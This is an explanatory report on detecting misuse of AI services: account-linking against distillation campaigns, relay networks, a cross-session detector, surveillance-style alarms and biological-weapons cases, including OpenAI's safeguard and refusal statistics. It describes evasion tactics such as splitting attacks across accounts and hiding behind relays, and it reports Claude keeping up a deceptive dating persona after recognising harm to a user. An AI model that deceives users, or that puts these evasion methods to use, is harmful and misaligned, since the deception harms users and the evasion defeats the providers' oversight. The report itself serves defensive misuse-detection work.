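| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

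A volume limit might catch an account that makes 850 requests a day, but it can't single out one that makes six, because plenty of ordinary customers do the same. Moonshot's operation was visible only when its accounts were examined as a group. Checking each account's country would not have been enough either, since most appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors and publishes totals without the account data that outsiders would need to check them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who attributes the June accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. He also points out that distillation is a common technique in the industry. Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't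 explain thousands of accounts with false identities. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, writing that Alibaba and five other companies had copied American models. According to the agencies, the operations deliberately use several providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that none of them sees all the activity. The agencies recommend comparing activity across companies. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would generate. These two signs can't show that two accounts belong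 to the same operator, but they reduce the number of accounts a provider has to compare.

### One account with many people behind it

Graph methods can also lead to the opposite error, merging unrelated people. The reseller relay that Anthropic found in its biology investigation served more than a dozen unrelated customers from one account. An investigator who read that account as one person's work would attribute all of those customers' interests to a single actor who does not exist.

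Anthropic found one relay that ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed requests meant to copy its model with requests from unrelated customers. If the operator of such a relay reuses payment cards or network connections, investigators can identify the relay from a graph of those links, but not which customer sent each request. Some of the accounts through which Alibaba reached Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing every exchange in those accounts to Alibaba would have overstated its use.

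The people behind a request may not know that they are using the model. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot was forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage to decide whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another was an engineer who revealed passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some from a technician working with data from a Russian defence agency. In all these cases, the account belonged to the company's relay network rather than to the person making the request.

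Investigators have to examine the content of a relay's traffic to separate its customers. They can compare languages, file names, projects and working hours, and group the sessions that seem to continue the same work. This is slower than matching payment cards.

Many providers let an application attach a stable identifier for the end user to each request, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains. The field is optional, and misuse by one customer of a shared application is harder to trace without it. A relay that exists to hide its customers will leave the field empty or invent values, so the identifier mainly helps providers avoid blaming a legitimate application for the behaviour of one of its users.

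### Two groups with ordinary-looking members

The dating-app studio described earlier operated more than 20 apps. Its 2.36 million messages averaged only about 36 per persona per day. The personas were instructed never to admit they were automated and to take each match through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. In a few exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the user might be coming to harm, for example when someone disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. Those passages indicated possible harm in the conversation but did not reveal the business behind it.

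Investigators could see the business only when they combined information from different sources. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a feature that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The apps' advertising promised real people, which made the thousands of artificial ones a deception. To defeat the app stores' similarity checks, the studio had made its apps look different from each other, even varying the names in the code. It reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway accounts, most of them affiliated with relay networks. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts, so a provider may shut down part of an operation like this without learning what it was for.

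A victim's complaint could help link a harmful message to the account that generated it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a procedure in which an authority sends a provider the text of the message and a narrow time window, and the provider searches its logs for a matching request. The complaint is needed because the provider can see the request and the account but not what happened to the answer, and the victim can see only the message. For the dating apps, a few complaints might have led to the accounts used to write the messages, if the studio had not altered the text and the logs still existed.

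Most accounts in a group may reveal little about it. Eight of the Russian drone team's nine accounts were ordinary, and the team's accounts dated from late 2025 and early 2026, months before the drone project began in mid-May. A detector that averaged activity over the group would have rated the group mostly harmless, and SynchroTrap would have discarded a group of nine without examining it.

Linking also determines who loses access. For its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. The eight ordinary accounts could therefore be banned because of the ninth. This makes sense if the same few people controlled all nine, since they could otherwise continue the drone work from another account. But if one of the eight had belonged to a flatmate or an unrelated client, nothing in that account's own content would have justified the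 ban.

### Innocent reasons for a link

Suppose 300 students receive the same assignment. They open accounts in the first week of term, connect through the university's network, paste in their lecturer's prompt and work hardest on the night before the deadline. Their accounts match in creation time, network address, prompt and hours of use, though each belongs to a different student. Employees of one company may also share a payment card.

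Internet addresses are a particular problem because some have so many users. At Facebook in 2013, most addresses had fewer than 100 people logging in per day, but a few had more than 100,000. An address with 100,000 users links about five billion pairs of accounts. If only three people use an address, two accounts sharing it is much stronger evidence that they have the same operator. A provider can therefore give more weight to links that are rarer among unrelated accounts.

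Adding up such weights can still mislead if all the links have the same cause. The students share an address, a prompt and a deadline because they are in the same class, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence. A better test is whether the accounts have anything in common that being in the same class would not explain.

The Jaccard index offers some protection against false links because it also counts the requests that two accounts don't share. If two students make 40 requests each in a week and five match, their similarity is 5 / (40 + 40 − 5), or about 0.07. But if they use their accounts only for the course, most of their requests may match, and their accounts will look much more like the spam accounts.

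Shared software can also make unrelated accounts look linked. A popular coding tool may put the same long instructions in front of every user's request, so a provider that compares complete prompts could link thousands of strangers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* notes that users of ordinary open-source programs ask for the ability to switch between API keys to avoid limits on the number of requests. This may break a provider's rules, but it doesn't mean they are copying its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that each of the common methods for extracting a model's reasoning can also have a benign use.

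Links can also go out of date. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so an address that an attacker used last month may now belong to someone else. The FBI therefore advised organisations in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) to find other evidence before blocking an address on its list.

A provider can reduce the harm from mistakes by giving users a chance to pass a check before it bans them. Facebook made users of accounts in suspicious groups solve a puzzle meant to stop bots. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or a connection from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. An innocent student could pass such a check, although some would reasonably object to having to show an identity document because of the network they use. Some attackers pass too. At Facebook, SynchroTrap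 caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts twice, partly because attackers or the accounts' real owners had solved the puzzle.

### Adding up what a user has obtained

Once a provider knows which sessions come from the same operator, it still has to judge them as a whole. In Anthropic's weapons cases, actors split their work to conceal its purpose. A group in Yemen used separate Claude sessions to write missile-guidance software, do research and review the code, and no single session revealed the full intent.

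Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a detector for this situation. Experts first list the capabilities required for each kind of attack they are worried about. For phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, these might be a form that captures login details, an email template and hosting instructions. A model then reads the outputs from each session and marks which of these capabilities they contain. It ignores the user's messages, because a user can easily invent a harmless reason for a request but still needs a working result.

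Each session j becomes a list of zeros and ones, v_j, with one position for every capability on the checklist. Magnet combines the lists with a logical OR:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR v_n

A position in V is 1 if at least one session has a 1 there. Suppose a user gets a login form in March, giving (1, 0, 0), and an email template in May, giving (0, 1, 0). V is then (1, 1, 0), meaning the user has two of the three capabilities. Magnet flags the user when the share of capabilities for any kind of attack reaches a threshold set by the provider. A reviewer can then see which capabilities the user has and which sessions they came from.

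Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately. The second, which they call compression, picked the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resembled descriptions of the attacks and had a model judge them together. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both precision and recall are high.

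| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision here follows from its other two scores. Judging sessions separately missed more than half the attacks, so looking across them clearly helps. The evidence that Magnet is the best way to do this is much weaker. If about half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than compression did. The test also had a much higher share of misuse than real traffic does, so precision would be lower in practice.

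Magnet lost less recall than the compression detector when the history contained many copies of one malicious session. The copies can fill the 20 places available to the compression detector and push out the rest of the attack. With 25 copies, that detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. In principle, Magnet's recall should not have fallen, because repeating a session can't turn a 1 on its checklist back into a 0. The loss must come from chance or from the model that reads the sessions, and the checklist is only as reliable as that model.

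The same property could cause trouble for innocent users. Magnet never removes a capability from its records, and a web developer may eventually produce a login form, an email template and hosting instructions for legitimate reasons. If each of the three has an independent 1% chance of appearing in any given session, the chance that all three have appeared after n sessions is (1 − 0.99ⁿ)³. That is less than 0.1% after 10 sessions, but about 25% after 100 and 86% after 300. A provider could delete old entries, but then a patient attacker could wait for them to expire.

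Isak and Dressman tested only phishing and an improvised incendiary device, and Magnet can find only attacks that someone has written a checklist for. They also assume that the attacker uses one user ID and doesn't adapt to the detector. An attacker who obtained each part through a different account would have only one item checked on each account's list. Isak and Dressman suggest combining activity by payment method, device or internet address instead, but mistakes in those links would then cause mistakes in Magnet's results. If a dozen web developers with 100 sessions each shared a relay account, the same formula would make it almost certain that the account had all three parts of a phishing attack, even if none of them had planned one.

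## Raising alarms when counts change: methods from disease surveillance

To look for misuse without comparing accounts, a provider can also count something every day, such as the requests its biology classifier flags, and investigate when the count rises above its usual level. Health departments have used this method, called syndromic surveillance, for more than two decades. They track signs of illness that appear before a diagnosis, such as emergency-room visits for vomiting, sales of flu medicine, calls to nurse hotlines and school absences.

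The inspiration for these methods came from Milwaukee, where a parasite in the drinking water made more than 400,000 people ill in 1993. Sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew about the outbreak, according to Michael Stoto's *Syndromic Surveillance* (2005). Interest grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001, because the victims of a biological attack might look like ordinary flu patients at first.

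### Four ways to set an alarm

The simplest methods compare today's count with a moving baseline. In the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the C1 method takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C1 needs only a week of data, so a health department can set it up for an event like the Olympic Games. But a gradual outbreak soon becomes part of the baseline. In simulations of large outbreaks, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) found that C1 missed a greater share of long outbreaks than of short ones. The C2 method reduces this problem by leaving a two-day gap between the baseline and today.

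The Farrington regression, which Public Health England has used for weekly counts of infections, usually draws on five years of history. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the formula for the expected count μ in week t:

log μ = θ + βt + δ

Here θ sets the general level, β is the long-term trend and δ adjusts for the time of year. The method gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks. It then calculates an upper limit for the current week and raises an alarm if the count reaches it. An AI provider that replaces its models every few months will struggle to find five years of comparable data.

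Analysts use the space-time scan statistic to find a cluster in a particular place. A program draws many overlapping circles on a map and combines each with recent periods of different lengths. For each combination, it compares the observed number of cases, c, with the number expected, E. If C is the total number of cases and c is greater than E, the score is

(c / E)^c × ((C − c) / (C − E))^(C − c)

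The program keeps the highest score, then shuffles the dates of the cases and searches again, perhaps 999 times. If 24 of the shuffles produce a score at least as high as the real one, a cluster this strong would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. An AI provider could use distances between embeddings instead of map distances to look for a topic with a sudden rise in use.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over several days:

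S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (x_t − mean)/SD − k)

Here x_t is the count on day t, SD is the standard deviation, and k is an allowance that the formula subtracts every day so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. Suppose a provider's biology classifier normally flags 50 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 7. The provider sets k to 0.5 and raises an alarm if S exceeds 4.

| Day | Flagged requests | Standard deviations above 50 | After subtracting k | S |
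|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 63 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 58 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 66 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The alarm goes off on day five. A rule that required a count more than three standard deviations above the mean, here more than 71 requests in a day, would not have raised an alarm all week.

Fricker and colleagues compared the two approaches after setting each to give one false signal per 100 days. They applied the CUSUM to the difference between each day's count and a regression forecast, which removed the effects of seasons and weekdays. In a scenario where outbreaks peaked at a quarter of the average daily count, C1 and C2 caught about 25% to 35% of them, while a CUSUM with an eight-week baseline caught nearly 80% of the longest outbreaks. When C1 and C2 caught an outbreak, they could be a day or two faster than the CUSUM.

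### The same counts with more users

The CUSUM in the example detected a real change in the number of flagged requests, but the rate of misuse may not have changed. Suppose the provider had just launched in another country and grown from 1 million users to 1.25 million. If the new users resemble the old ones, the classifier should now flag an average of 62.5 requests a day. Per 100,000 users, the count was 5.0 before the launch and 4.2, 4.8, 5.0, 4.6 and 5.3 on the five days of the alarm. With a mean of 62.5 in the formula, S stays at zero.

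User growth is a confound, an innocent cause that produces the same signal as misuse. Health departments face a similar problem when their surveillance coverage changes. Between 2001 and 2004, New York City's surveillance system grew from 28 emergency departments to 48, and from about 57% of the city's emergency visits to about 90%. That growth alone would have raised raw counts by more than half.

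### A thousand series, ten false alarms a day

A provider that tracks 20 kinds of misuse in 50 countries has 1,000 series of counts. If each series gives one false alarm per 100 days, the provider will get ten false alarms a day on average.

England's health service has faced this problem on a larger scale. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service's software checked more than 12,000 series every day and raised about 100 alarms. Epidemiologists judged that about one alarm in 1,000 required public health action and another six in 1,000 required further monitoring. Lake and colleagues trained a classifier on 67,505 of these decisions to test whether it could help sort the alarms. It identified only 51.5% of the alarms that the epidemiologists had acted on, so it could not safely have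 replaced them.

It helps to work out how many false alarms to expect. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* does this for death rates at 135 English hospital trusts, in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Each combination of trust and group had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, so up to 17 false alarms would be expected a year, or 49 over three years. There were 255 alerts in that time, so chance alone may explain about 19% of them, though the calculation can't identify which ones.

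A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more outbreaks. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, the sensitivity of C2 for smaller outbreaks fell from 86% to 11% when the false-alarm rate went from about 5% to 1%. The sensitivity of one version of the paper's own method fell only from 100% to 94%, so a better algorithm can reduce this loss. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tested an even lower rate, about one false alarm per 1,000 days, and the best method caught 27% of outbreaks in their first week.

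The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. For each of m series, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing has changed, and ranks the series from the smallest p-value to the largest. The analyst then finds the last rank i at which the p-value is no greater than (i/m) × q, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms, and raises an alarm for every series up to that rank. With 1,000 series and q at 10%, a single unusual series triggers an alarm only if its p-value is 0.0001 or less, but if ten series rise together, 0.001 is enough for each. The procedure is therefore better at detecting broad changes than isolated ones, but a product launch or a news story also tends to move many series at once.

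Fricker and colleagues point out that any of these methods will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) mentions a newer tool, the e-process, which researchers have used to track risk over time. An e-process starts at 1, and each day's data multiply it by a factor that averages no more than 1 while nothing has changed. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the monitoring continues. This limits false alarms caused by chance, but a growing user base can still trigger one.

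### How well the alarms have worked

Stoto describes a simulation that added cases to the flu records of a typical urban hospital. When nine extra cases arrived over two days, three times the daily average, the system had only about a 50% chance of detecting them. When eighteen cases were spread over nine days, the chance of detection was no better by the ninth day. These results apply outside the flu season. In winter the hospital would need a higher threshold, and an attack with flu-like symptoms would be harder to detect.

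Tests on real outbreaks have given mixed results. In a study that Stoto summarises, four research teams searched data from five metropolitan areas for 15 known outbreaks. At a rate of one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best algorithms found all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically found six of the seven gastrointestinal ones. Investigators had already identified these outbreaks in the same data, which probably made the test easier.

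New York City's alarm system performed much worse. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed 236 alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea. Some reflected citywide waves of norovirus and rotavirus. Over the same period, the health department learned of 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks from other sources, none of which the system had detected. In 36 of these outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In two others, hospital staff recorded the patients under a group label such as "school incident", which the software could not match to a symptom.

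Balter and colleagues then examined an outbreak at a primary school, where 65 of 150 sick children had gone to one hospital. The hospital was not part of the system, so they added its data and ran the analysis again. This time it showed six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postal area, against an expected 0.2. But such an excess was not unusual among the system's alarms, so the department would probably not have investigated. Analysing school-age children separately gave a much stronger signal, but splitting all the department's data by age and combination of symptoms would have produced another 296 alarms a year.

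Small outbreaks are the main weakness elsewhere too. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* evaluates the system in the Solomon Islands, whose algorithm detected 11.8% of outbreaks that caused a small increase in patients and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that applied the scan statistic to emergency calls and whose first 85 alarms were all false.

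*The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that syndromic surveillance works for this purpose. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of past outbreaks that reported it, and above 70% in simulations. Medicine sales, which had looked promising in Milwaukee, had a sensitivity of only 4% to 14% in a study of the San Francisco area. A broader review, *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, counted 42 articles in which an early warning system worked on its own and three in which it was ineffective. But the 42 successes concerned pandemic-wide outbreaks, which are much easier to detect.

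### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure in disease surveillance is Google's attempt, begun in November 2008, to estimate US flu levels from internet searches. Like an AI provider, Google was counting the use of its own product. Its engineers had compared 50 million common search queries with doctors' reports of flu-like illness from 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 that gave the best match.

With only 1,152 data points to match, many search queries could fit by coincidence. Searches for "high school basketball" followed the flu closely because both peak in winter. The engineers left that query out, but the remaining ones could still follow the winter season more closely than the flu.

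The difference mattered in spring 2009, when a new strain, H1N1, arrived outside the usual season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's estimates showed only 3% of the national increase in illness that doctors reported. In New York, the model's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in flu reports during the years engineers used to build it, but only 3% afterwards.

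Google revised the model in autumn 2009, and the new version's estimates were too high instead of too low. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of visits to doctors, when the true figure was 6.1%. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, reports the usual explanation, that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. That may explain part of the error, but not two years of it. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, so one search about flu could easily lead to several. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

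The search data still contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, combined Google's estimates with doctors' reports from the previous three weeks, which reduced the error by 44% overall and 80% in the 2012–13 season. Google could have avoided its worst mistakes by regularly checking its estimates against an independent measure.

### What else moves a count of flagged requests

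After the anthrax letters of 2001, only five people in the Washington area were known to have suffered health effects, but so many others went to emergency rooms to be checked that surveillance systems raised alarms. News can raise the number of flagged requests on an AI service in the same way. For example, a report of a ricin poisoning would probably lead many people to ask a chatbot about ricin.

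Counts also change with the calendar. Microbiology students revise before exams, and people write more campaign material (which Anthropic prohibits) before elections. A new coding tool also leads to more questions about software security, a subject on which Anthropic's classifiers have raised false alarms.

Changing the classifier can affect the count of detected misuse as much as gaining users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared two monitors, each set to flag at most 5% of a sample of harmless sessions. The paper's own monitor, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, detected 93.1% of harmful passages. The other, a second language model that reads the text, detected 72.7%. A provider that switched from the second monitor to the first would catch about 28% more of the same misuse, which would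 look like a sudden increase in the threat on a chart of confirmed cases.

### Corrections and their limits

The usual way to correct for growth is to use rates instead of raw counts. In *An Early Warning System Based on Syndromic Surveillance*, Italian officials divided each day's cases at immigration centres by the number of people staying there. A provider can divide flagged requests by users or by total requests, but the two rates may show different trends. If customers start running automated agents that send thousands of harmless requests, the flagged share of requests will fall even if misuse stays the same.

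Dividing by users can also hide a real increase. Suppose the 250,000 new users in the earlier example had joined for a photo-editing feature and never asked about biology. The expected number of flagged requests would still be 50 a day, so a rise to 62 would be real, but the rate per user would look normal.

The provider can also use a control series, a count that the innocent cause should affect but misuse should not. After news of a poisoning, for example, it could compare flagged requests about ricin with ordinary questions about ricin's history. If both rise by half, the news is the likely explanation. If only the flagged requests rise, the provider has a better reason to investigate. But the provider has to think of an innocent cause before it can choose a control for it, and a control with small or erratic counts adds noise.

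The provider can run the old classifier on new traffic to separate a change in misuse from a change of classifier. If the old one flags 50 requests from the same day's traffic and the new one flags 64, the difference of 14 comes from the classifier. The comparison is less reliable if the new classifier also blocks requests, since users may rephrase and try again, which creates traffic the old system would not have received. The old classifier will also become less accurate as usage drifts away from the examples it was trained on.

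The provider could instead run the new classifier on old traffic, but only if it still has the content. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't rescore last year's exam season. If customers have zero data retention, both classifiers have to score each request as it arrives.

The correction that worked for Google Flu Trends is the hardest for an AI provider to copy, because it relied on doctors' reports that reached the CDC within a week or two and did not depend on Google's searches. A provider can have people review a random sample of flagged requests every week to see whether the share that is real misuse has changed. But the reviewers would still have to guess at intent, and they would learn nothing about misuse that the classifier had missed.

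### Small and hidden misuse

A provider that has kept the content of requests can investigate an alarm more easily than a health department can. Stoto notes that if a hospital sees 55 flu patients when it expects 50, nobody can tell which five are the excess, so officials have to investigate all 55. They may need to telephone doctors and collect samples, whereas a provider with 55 requests to investigate can read them.

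But an infectious disease spreads from person to person, and many of those who fall ill seek help, so an outbreak becomes easier to detect as it grows. Someone planning serious harm may work alone and take care not to trigger the classifier. If the classifier missed the three fermentation conversations described earlier, they would not affect the count. Even if it flagged all three on the same day, they would add only 3/7, or about 0.43, to a CUSUM that has to pass 4 to raise an alarm.

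## Inferring biological misuse from usage

To find someone who works alone, a provider has to judge the work itself. In biology, that means distinguishing a weapons effort from vaccine or drug research, even though both may involve the same organisms and many of the same questions.

A signal helps only if it appears more often in one kind of work than in the other. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

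likelihood ratio = P(signal | weapons effort) / P(signal | legitimate research)

The vertical bar means "given". If a signal appears in 90% of weapons efforts and 30% of legitimate projects, its ratio is 3. A signal with a ratio of 1 is useless, however suspicious it looks. Nobody can measure these ratios well for biological weapons, because there are so few known cases. Anthropic believes its September 2026 report was the first in which a private company published evidence that its platform may have been misused to develop such weapons. Even without good measurements, one can reason about which signals are likely to be strong.

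### What a provider can look for

The topic of a request is the easiest signal to detect. Few users ask about dangerous pathogens, so a classifier that recognises the topic can set aside nearly all traffic. Topic is much less useful for judging the remaining users, since a vaccine developer and a weapon maker may study the same virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

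A provider can also look at a request's depth, meaning how close it comes to practical work. Anyone might ask how a virus causes fever, but a person who asks why yesterday's experiment failed probably has a laboratory. Depth therefore helps a provider separate students from working scientists and estimate how much harm an answer could do, but it is weak evidence of what a scientist intends.

A sequence of tasks can reveal more than a single request. Growing a virus is consistent with vaccine research, but growing it and then asking how to load it into a device that disperses it is not. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of actor, that OpenAI uses to map the stages of making a weapon. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps.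 Requests about the late stages should have a very high likelihood ratio, but the early stages look like ordinary research, and an actor can avoid asking the model about the late ones.

The user's institution and attempts at concealment are signals about the person rather than the work. These signals played a large part in the five biological cases Anthropic published.

### The five cases

In the chikungunya case described earlier, the blocked grant application was suspicious because of its link to the military institute and because it proposed to make the virus more harmful. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. This wording may have been a disguise, or it may have been accurate, since researchers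 often weaken a virus to make a vaccine. The purpose of the research remained unknown.

The bird flu researcher was studying how highly pathogenic strains adapt to mammals. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans, so a strain that did could be catastrophic. The researcher also connected through rented American servers and used a private email service with an automatically generated username. The classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weaker models. But the researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, and the results could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The experiments were at a very early stage of planning, so it was unclear whether they would go ahead.

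In the third case, a customer of the reseller relay used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The classifier allowed the work because the work's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep a virus dangerous. No one can tell from a draft application whether anyone funded the project or carried it out.

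Anthropic had several reasons to suspect the researcher who built the venom atlas. The work was part of a state-supported programme, some of the molecules were derived from toxins under export control, and international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins in the researcher's location. The researcher had also cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design. Anthropic treats these citations as a sign that the researcher knew of the risk, but a conscientious scientist would cite the same articles. The classifier let most of the work through, and nobody outside the programme knows whether it will use the atlas for anything other than medicines.

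In the fifth case, a researcher in a national programme used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The virus's place on that list is weak evidence of a weapons effort, because the list exists to encourage research on vaccines and treatments. More suspiciously, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague in quarterly progress reports. The researcher might have been hiding weapons work, protecting unpublished results or following the programme's secrecy rules. Again, the classifier let most of the work through.

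Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the last two cases. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check how suspicious the affiliations were.

### Judging the user as well as the request

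A classifier can't identify intent from content alone, so Anthropic argues that providers need information about the account and the institution behind it, stored records they can search for misuse, and programmes that restrict the most capable biology models to verified users.

The argument holds for a single request, because a classifier that reads only the words must treat two people who send the same words alike. It is less convincing for a long record, since Anthropic itself says that interactions which look harmless separately can show clear warning signs when investigators analyse them together.

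Much of the institutional evidence in the five cases also came from the content of conversations. The chikungunya application named where the work would happen, and the venom researcher told Claude about the state programme. Anyone who reads Anthropic's report now knows to leave such details out, so a provider that wants reliable information about institutions will have to get it from outside the conversation.

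Even reliable information about institutions may be weak evidence of intent. Anthropic's 30-day review of adversarial state institutions started from affiliation and found mostly ordinary civilian science, so affiliation alone would have been a poor way to identify weapons work. Some of the projects had notable dual-use potential, but so does some research at American and European institutes. Without a similar review of those institutes, we can't tell whether dual-use work is more common at the institutions Anthropic examined. The review could also have missed researchers who hid their affiliation.

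Military involvement is also ambiguous evidence of misuse. Armies have long worked on vaccines because infectious diseases disable soldiers, and the US Army developed an experimental vaccine against chikungunya. A military institute's involvement is a reasonable cause for a closer look, but for some diseases it may be only slightly more common in misuse than in legitimate research.

Concealment can be similarly weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries where these researchers worked, so anyone who uses it there has to disguise their location, whether they are designing a weapon or studying crop diseases. Within that group, hiding one's location has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and proves only that the user broke Anthropic's regional rule. Hiding the subject of the research is more informative, because the regional rule gives nobody a reason to do that. But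 if the classifier also blocks honest work, honest scientists have a reason to hide their subject too.

Deciding which states count as adversarial and which research is too dangerous to assist is partly political. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, as saying that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

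### From a blocked answer to a banned account

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for biology. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology or another restricted subject. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If that activity suggests the answer is harmful, the system pauses the text until a separate check confirms or rules this out.

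These layers restrict some dual-use work as well as plainly dangerous requests. For example, OpenAI's monitor can block help with troubleshooting certain virus experiments.

The system card gives results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's tests of the models without the monitors. The last two come from BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which ran it on Astra with safeguards in place.

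| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign requests not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| BioTIER: requests meant for refusal that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER: benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

On BioTIER, the share of dangerous requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, but the share of benign requests refused, which includes those given evasive answers, rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate, so most people who are refused will be doing nothing wrong.

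The 82.9% figure measures sensitivity to dangerous requests, meaning those SecureBio decided in advance that a model should refuse. It doesn't measure sensitivity to dangerous people, because a vaccine researcher could send one of these requests for a good reason, and a weapon maker could send only requests on the benign list.

Refusals can also affect what happens to an account. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to get practical help that the company's biological policy doesn't allow are one reason to act. OpenAI can add monitoring, make the model refuse a wider range of requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

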